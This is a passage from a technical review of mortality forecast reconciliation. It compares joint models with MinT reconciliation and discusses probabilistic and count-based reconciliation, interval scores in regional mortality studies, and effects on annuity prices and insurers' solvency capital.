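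Nigri and colleagues describe the model's uncertainty as well calibrated, meaning that its intervals contain the outcomes about as often as they should. They support this with plots of death rates at ages 20, 40, 60 and 80, but don't report the usual check, which is the percentage of the later death rates that fell inside the intervals.

### Joint models compared with reconciliation

Reconciliation lets the forecaster choose a different method for each cause, such as a model with cohort effects for lung cancer and a straight line for stroke. A joint model has to describe all causes with one structure. This difference matters most when someone has outside knowledge about a particular cause. Boumezoued and colleagues built a tool that lets actuaries enter opinions cause by cause. Suppose there are two causes, A and B, and an expert believes that deaths from B will be 100 per 100,000 lower than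 forecast. If the causes are forecast separately and added up, the total also falls by 100 per 100,000. In a model that multiplies a total by each cause's share, lowering B's share moves those deaths to A and leaves the total unchanged, unless the expert also changes the total.

Reconciliation gives a result in between. With the error variances used earlier (900 for the total, 100 for A and 1,600 for B), the reconciled total falls by only 35, because it also depends on the separate forecast of the total, which the expert has not changed. To lower the reconciled total further, the expert would have to lower that forecast too or give the new forecast for B a smaller variance.

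When the separate forecast of the total differs from the sum of the cause forecasts by 128, the forecaster also learns that at least one trend can't continue. A joint model never produces this warning, and it has no second forecast to average with the first, so any error in its time index spreads to every cause.

Joint models don't need an error covariance matrix for hundreds of series, which can't be estimated from short mortality records. They also can't produce negative death rates, which reconciliation sometimes does for rare causes. Their forecasts are easier to explain, at least in the simpler models, where the death rate from a cause declines because total mortality is falling or because the cause's share of it is. Reconciliation, by contrast, may change the forecast for one cause because of the error variance of another.

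The amount of computation depends more on the particular model than on the approach. A compositional model needs little more than one matrix decomposition. Nigri and colleagues ran three simulations of 3,000 draws for each fit, and acknowledge that their method can be computationally demanding with many ages, years and causes. Reconciliation is a single formula once the forecaster has the base forecasts and the weights.

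A forecaster could also produce the base forecasts with a joint model and then reconcile them with a separate forecast of the total. In work on monthly and annual deaths, Li and colleagues found "very limited benefit" from reconciling a joint model's forecasts, but both forecasts in that study came from the same time index.

No published study appears to have tested reconciliation against a compositional or Dirichlet model on the same deaths. Dong and colleagues mention reconciliation as an alternative when there are few zeros, but don't try it. Nigri and colleagues fitted separate Lee-Carter models to the six causes and to the total, which is most of what such a test requires. That makes seven series at each age, so W would have only 28 values to estimate from 19 years of errors. Reconciling the Lee-Carter forecasts with MinT would show whether their own model still has an advantage over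 them.

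## Reconciling forecast distributions and small death counts

To decide how much capital to hold, an insurer needs the probability of much higher mortality as well as a forecast of 801 deaths per 100,000. If separate models produce the distributions for total deaths and for each cause, those distributions can be inconsistent, just as single forecasts can. The sum of claims simulated by cause then doesn't match the distribution the insurer uses for total claims.

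Planners need distributions too, because shortages often cost more than surpluses. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a manager who divides 85 units of stock between two shops with expected sales of 40 and 60. A missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold unit in the first shop, but only 1.5 times as much in the second. Sending 51 units to the first shop and 34 to the second costs the least on average. If the manager instead sends each shop its expected sales given total sales of 85, the first shop gets only 28 units and the average cost is 61% higher. A health planner who divides a fixed number of beds between diseases faces the same kind of problem.

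### Why the ends of intervals don't add up

A forecast distribution is coherent if it gives probability only to combinations of values that add up. In every simulated future, total deaths then equal the sum of deaths by cause. The endpoints of the prediction intervals for each cause still do not, and should not, sum to the endpoints for the total.

Suppose 11 causes have equally uncertain and independent forecasts. They are very unlikely to all reach their upper limits in the same year, so adding the limits gives an interval for the total that is about 3.3 (the square root of 11) times too wide. The limits add up exactly only if the causes always rise and fall together. Hu and Kang prove that linear reconciliation generally can't preserve percentiles other than the median. On Australian tourism data, they calculated the national 95th percentile by reconciling the distribution and then taking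 its percentile, and again by taking percentiles first and then reconciling them. With bottom-up forecasting, the two results typically differed by 1.6 times the width of the reconciled 90% interval.

### Reconciling a normal distribution

If the base forecasts follow a joint normal distribution with mean ŷ and covariance matrix W, the reconciled forecasts are also normal, with

mean = S G ŷ, covariance = S G W G′ S′

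For MinT, the covariance matrix simplifies to

W − W C′ (C W C′)⁻¹ C W

The subtracted matrix has no negative entries on its diagonal, so reconciliation never widens an interval in this calculation. In the example of causes A and B, with independent errors, the variance of the total falls from 900 to 900 × (1 − 900/2,600), or about 588.

| Series | Base forecast (standard deviation) | 95% interval | Reconciled forecast (standard deviation) | 95% interval |
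|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 757 (30) | 698–816 | 801 (24) | 754–849 |
| Cause A | 274 (10) | 254–294 | 269 (10) | 250–288 |
| Cause B | 611 (40) | 533–689 | 532 (25) | 484–581 |

Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework*, proved that MinT gives the best logarithmic score when the base forecasts are normal. This score is minus the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave the outcome, so lower is better. MinT also scores better than equal weights for every individual series. Nugteren and colleagues point out that no such guarantee exists for other distributions.

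### Narrower is not safer

If both causes continue on their trends, total mortality will be 885, above the reconciled interval of 754 to 849. Cause B will be at 611, which is outside its reconciled interval but inside its wider base interval.

The formula for the covariance doesn't include the gap, so the reconciled intervals are as narrow as they would be if the base forecasts had agreed perfectly. But a gap of 128 is strong evidence that something is wrong with those forecasts. When physicists average measurements that disagree by more than their stated errors, they often enlarge all the errors by a common factor. Here the gap is 2.5 standard errors, and multiplying the standard deviations by 2.5 would widen the interval for the total to about 682 to 921, which includes 885. A factor based on a single gap is crude, but it makes the intervals reflect the disagreement.

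If W omits shocks that affect a cause and the total equally, the reconciled point forecasts don't change, but the prediction intervals are too narrow. For example, if severe winters add independent shocks with a standard deviation of 30 to deaths from A, and hence to total deaths, the reconciled standard deviation of the total is 39, but a W that omits these shocks gives 24.

### Reconciling simulations one by one

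When the distributions aren't normal, the forecaster can simulate values for every series and reconcile each simulated set separately. Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and co-authors developed the theory of this approach in a 2023 paper. Suppose one simulation gives 780 for the total, 270 for A and 650 for B. A and B add up to 140 more than the total, and the usual weights change the three values to 828, 265 and 564 (the sum is off by 1 because of rounding). Repeating this thousands of times produces a coherent distribution, from which the forecaster can read any percentile.

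The result depends on how the forecaster combines the simulated values into sets. Drawing them independently gives the standard deviation of 24 above. Another method, ranked sampling, sorts the simulated values for each series and reconciles the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. This assumes the forecasts move together perfectly, and it raises the standard deviation of the reconciled total to 37, compared with 30 before reconciliation. So reconciliation can narrow or widen the interval for the same forecasts, depending on an assumption about how their errors are related.

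### Small counts

Linear reconciliation can produce negative or fractional death counts, which are impossible, because it treats deaths as continuous quantities that can take any value. Suppose separate Poisson forecasts for a small district have means of one death from cause C, three from cause D and two in total. If a simulation gives no deaths from C, three from D and one in total, reconciliation with Poisson variances changes these counts to −0.33, 2 and 1.67.

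Replacing negative values with zero would break the sums. Non-negative reconciliation finds the closest coherent forecasts in which no series is below zero. Standard quadratic programming software can solve this problem. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026), a guide to reconciliation software, cites *Optimal Non-negative Forecast Reconciliation* on this method. In the earlier example, where cause A was split into two causes with forecasts of 264 and 10, equal weights gave the rare cause a death rate of −22. The non-negative solution sets it to zero and shares the remaining gap of 118 equally, giving 225 for the rest of A, 572 for B and 796 for the total (again with rounding).

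The geometric guarantee still holds after this change because the allowed values form a convex set, and moving a forecast to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from an outcome inside the set. But the forecasts can still be fractions, and a forecast of exactly zero deaths from a rare cause is usually too low.

Conditioning avoids both problems. Corani, Azzimonti and co-authors proposed it in 2021 using Bayes' rule, and Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani developed it for counts in 2024. The forecaster lists the possible combinations of deaths by cause and multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of its total under the separate forecast of total deaths. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the probabilities add up to one.

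In the district example, the base forecasts give a probability of 8.2% to no deaths from C and three from D, and the forecast of the total gives 18.0% to three deaths. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1.5%. Dividing that by 12.2%, the sum of the products for all combinations, gives a reconciled probability of about 12%. The method gives averages of 0.64 deaths from C, 1.92 from D and 2.56 in total, close to MinT's 0.67, 2.00 and 2.67. But every possible outcome is a whole number, and the method also gives a 51% probability of no deaths from C. For normal forecasts, Nugteren and colleagues report that the averages from conditioning approach those of MinT.

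Conditioning can make mortality forecasts too confident. It usually treats the forecast of total deaths as independent evidence, but that forecast is based on the same deaths as the forecasts by cause.

*Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) instead uses a matrix to take probability from combinations of counts that don't add up and give it to those that do. The researchers choose the matrix that minimises the Brier score on past data. This score is the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. The matrix grows quickly. With zero to nine deaths from each of two causes, there are 1,900 combinations of the causes and the total, of which 100 add up, so an unrestricted matrix has 190,000 entries. To limit this growth, the researchers reconcile large hierarchies in smaller steps.

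Death rates create further difficulties because they are ratios. Suppose a town will have either 10 deaths among 100 very old people or 40 among 200, with equal probability. The average rate is 15%, but average deaths divided by average population is 16.7%. In a table of averages, the rate therefore won't equal deaths divided by population, even if it does in every simulated future. Conditioning is also ambiguous for ratios. Hu and Kang show that requiring deaths to equal rate times exposure gives a different distribution from requiring the rate to equal deaths divided by exposure. The second version gives more probability to large populations, because the same small mismatch in the rate corresponds to a larger mismatch in deaths when the population is large.

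### Intervals in mortality studies

The studies of regional mortality described earlier also tested forecast intervals. They used the interval score, which for an 80% interval is

width + 10 × the distance by which the outcome falls outside

Shang simulated Australian infant mortality by resampling the historical series, fitting a new ARIMA model to each resampled series and generating future paths from it. Shang and Hyndman resampled past forecast errors for Japan. Shang and Steven Haberman used similar methods for Japanese people aged 60 and over in *Grouped multivariate and functional time series forecasting* (2017). Their *Reconciling forecasts of age distribution of death counts* (2017) applied reconciliation to life-table deaths in Japan, which they forecast with a compositional model.

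The table shows average interval scores divided by those of the unreconciled forecasts, so a value below 1 means reconciliation helped. The most detailed level is state or prefecture by sex.

| Data | Country, bottom-up | Country, reconciled from all levels | Most detailed, bottom-up | Most detailed, reconciled from all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian infants | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
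| Japan, all ages | 1.17 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Japan, ages 60 and over | 1.21 | 1.53 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Japan, life-table deaths | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

(Bottom-up forecasting doesn't change the most detailed level, so small differences there come from random simulation.)

In the first three rows, reconciliation made the national intervals worse, although it had improved the national point forecasts in both Japanese studies and, with equal weights, in Australia. Shang suggests that errors in the forecast exposure shares caused this in Australia. But when Shang repeated the test with the actual shares, the national score for equal weights was still 2.7 times the score for the unreconciled intervals, so those errors explain only about a third of the difference.

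The Australian intervals were probably much too wide. For forecasts 20 years ahead, the national forecast with equal weights missed by only 0.5 deaths per 1,000, but its interval score was 15.6. If the interval was centred on the forecast, it must have contained the outcome and been 15.6 wide, because an interval too narrow to contain the outcome would have scored at most 5.2. Australian infant mortality was only about 5 per 1,000 by then. Otherwise, the interval was centred far from the forecast, which would be no better.

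Shang and Hyndman conclude that bottom-up forecasting gave the best intervals overall. That conclusion relies partly on large improvements for Japan's eight regions, but the published scores for the unreconciled regional forecasts are identical to those for the 47 prefectures, which looks like a copying error. For the prefectures, bottom-up forecasting reduced the score by 9% and reconciliation from all levels reduced it by 13%.

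The life-table study is the most favourable to reconciliation, but it tests only two five-year periods. Its summing matrix also contains only ones and zeros. Because every life table has 100,000 deaths, the tables for men and women can't add up to the table for both sexes without some rescaling, which the published method leaves out.

None of these four studies reports coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals. A lower score could mean better coverage or just narrower intervals, so the improvements at detailed levels don't show that the intervals became more reliable.

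### Annuities and solvency capital

Small changes in mortality forecasts can matter to companies that sell annuities, which pay a regular income while the customer lives. The 2017 study of Japanese people aged 60 and over priced annuities for women in one region at 3% interest. An annuity paying an 80-year-old $1 a year for up to 15 years cost $9.85 with unreconciled forecasts, $9.84 with bottom-up forecasts and $9.96 with equal-weight reconciliation. For 10,000 customers receiving $20,000 a year, the difference between the unreconciled and equal-weight prices is about $22 million. The forecasts run to 2055, so it is too early to tell which price is right.

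Life insurers face the opposite risk, and European rules known as Solvency II require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. In *Hierarchical Mortality Forecasting with EVT Tails*, Li and Chen (2022) estimated this capital from monthly US deaths at ages 35 to 64, split by sex and single year of age. They fitted seasonal ARIMA models to the 63 series. For most series, they used extreme value theory (EVT), which fits a separate distribution to the largest 5% of past errors so that simulated shocks can exceed any in the record. They then reconciled the simulations with MinT and ranked sampling.

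Models fitted to data up to 2009 produced 99% intervals for 2010 to 2019. For total deaths, MinT's intervals scored 4% worse than the unreconciled ones over the first year, but 19% better over ten years. Bottom-up intervals scored more than twice as badly as either. These results come from only one starting date.

Li and Chen then calculated the capital for an imaginary insurer covering 6% of Americans at these ages for $500,000 each. These are the figures in billions of dollars, with extreme-value tails and 1% interest:

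| Length of policies | Unreconciled | Bottom-up | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.23 | 2.11 | 5.28 |
| 5 years | 9.90 | 5.23 | 9.96 |
| 10 years | 26.79 | 25.29 | 27.40 |

MinT raised the requirement by only 1% to 2% compared with the unreconciled forecasts. (The paper's text gives larger percentages that don't match its table.) For ten-year policies, adding the extreme-value tails raised MinT's requirement by 9%, so the tails mattered more than reconciliation. Li and Chen treat the higher requirement as evidence that other methods leave insurers short of capital. But ranked sampling assumes that deaths at all ages surge together, which raises the requirement whether or not the assumption is true. The assumption is reasonable for a pandemic but poor for random variation between single years of age.

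Li and Chen also fitted the models to data up to 2020 and calculated a limit for each month of 2021 that deaths should exceed only once in 200 months. Deaths exceeded the MinT limit in five of the 12 months. In September, 111,267 people died, 31% more than the limit. Deaths exceeded the limits from the unreconciled forecasts with extreme-value tails in the same five months, so reconciliation didn't improve coverage. When the forecasts didn't include those tails, deaths exceeded the limit in all 12 months, with or without reconciliation.
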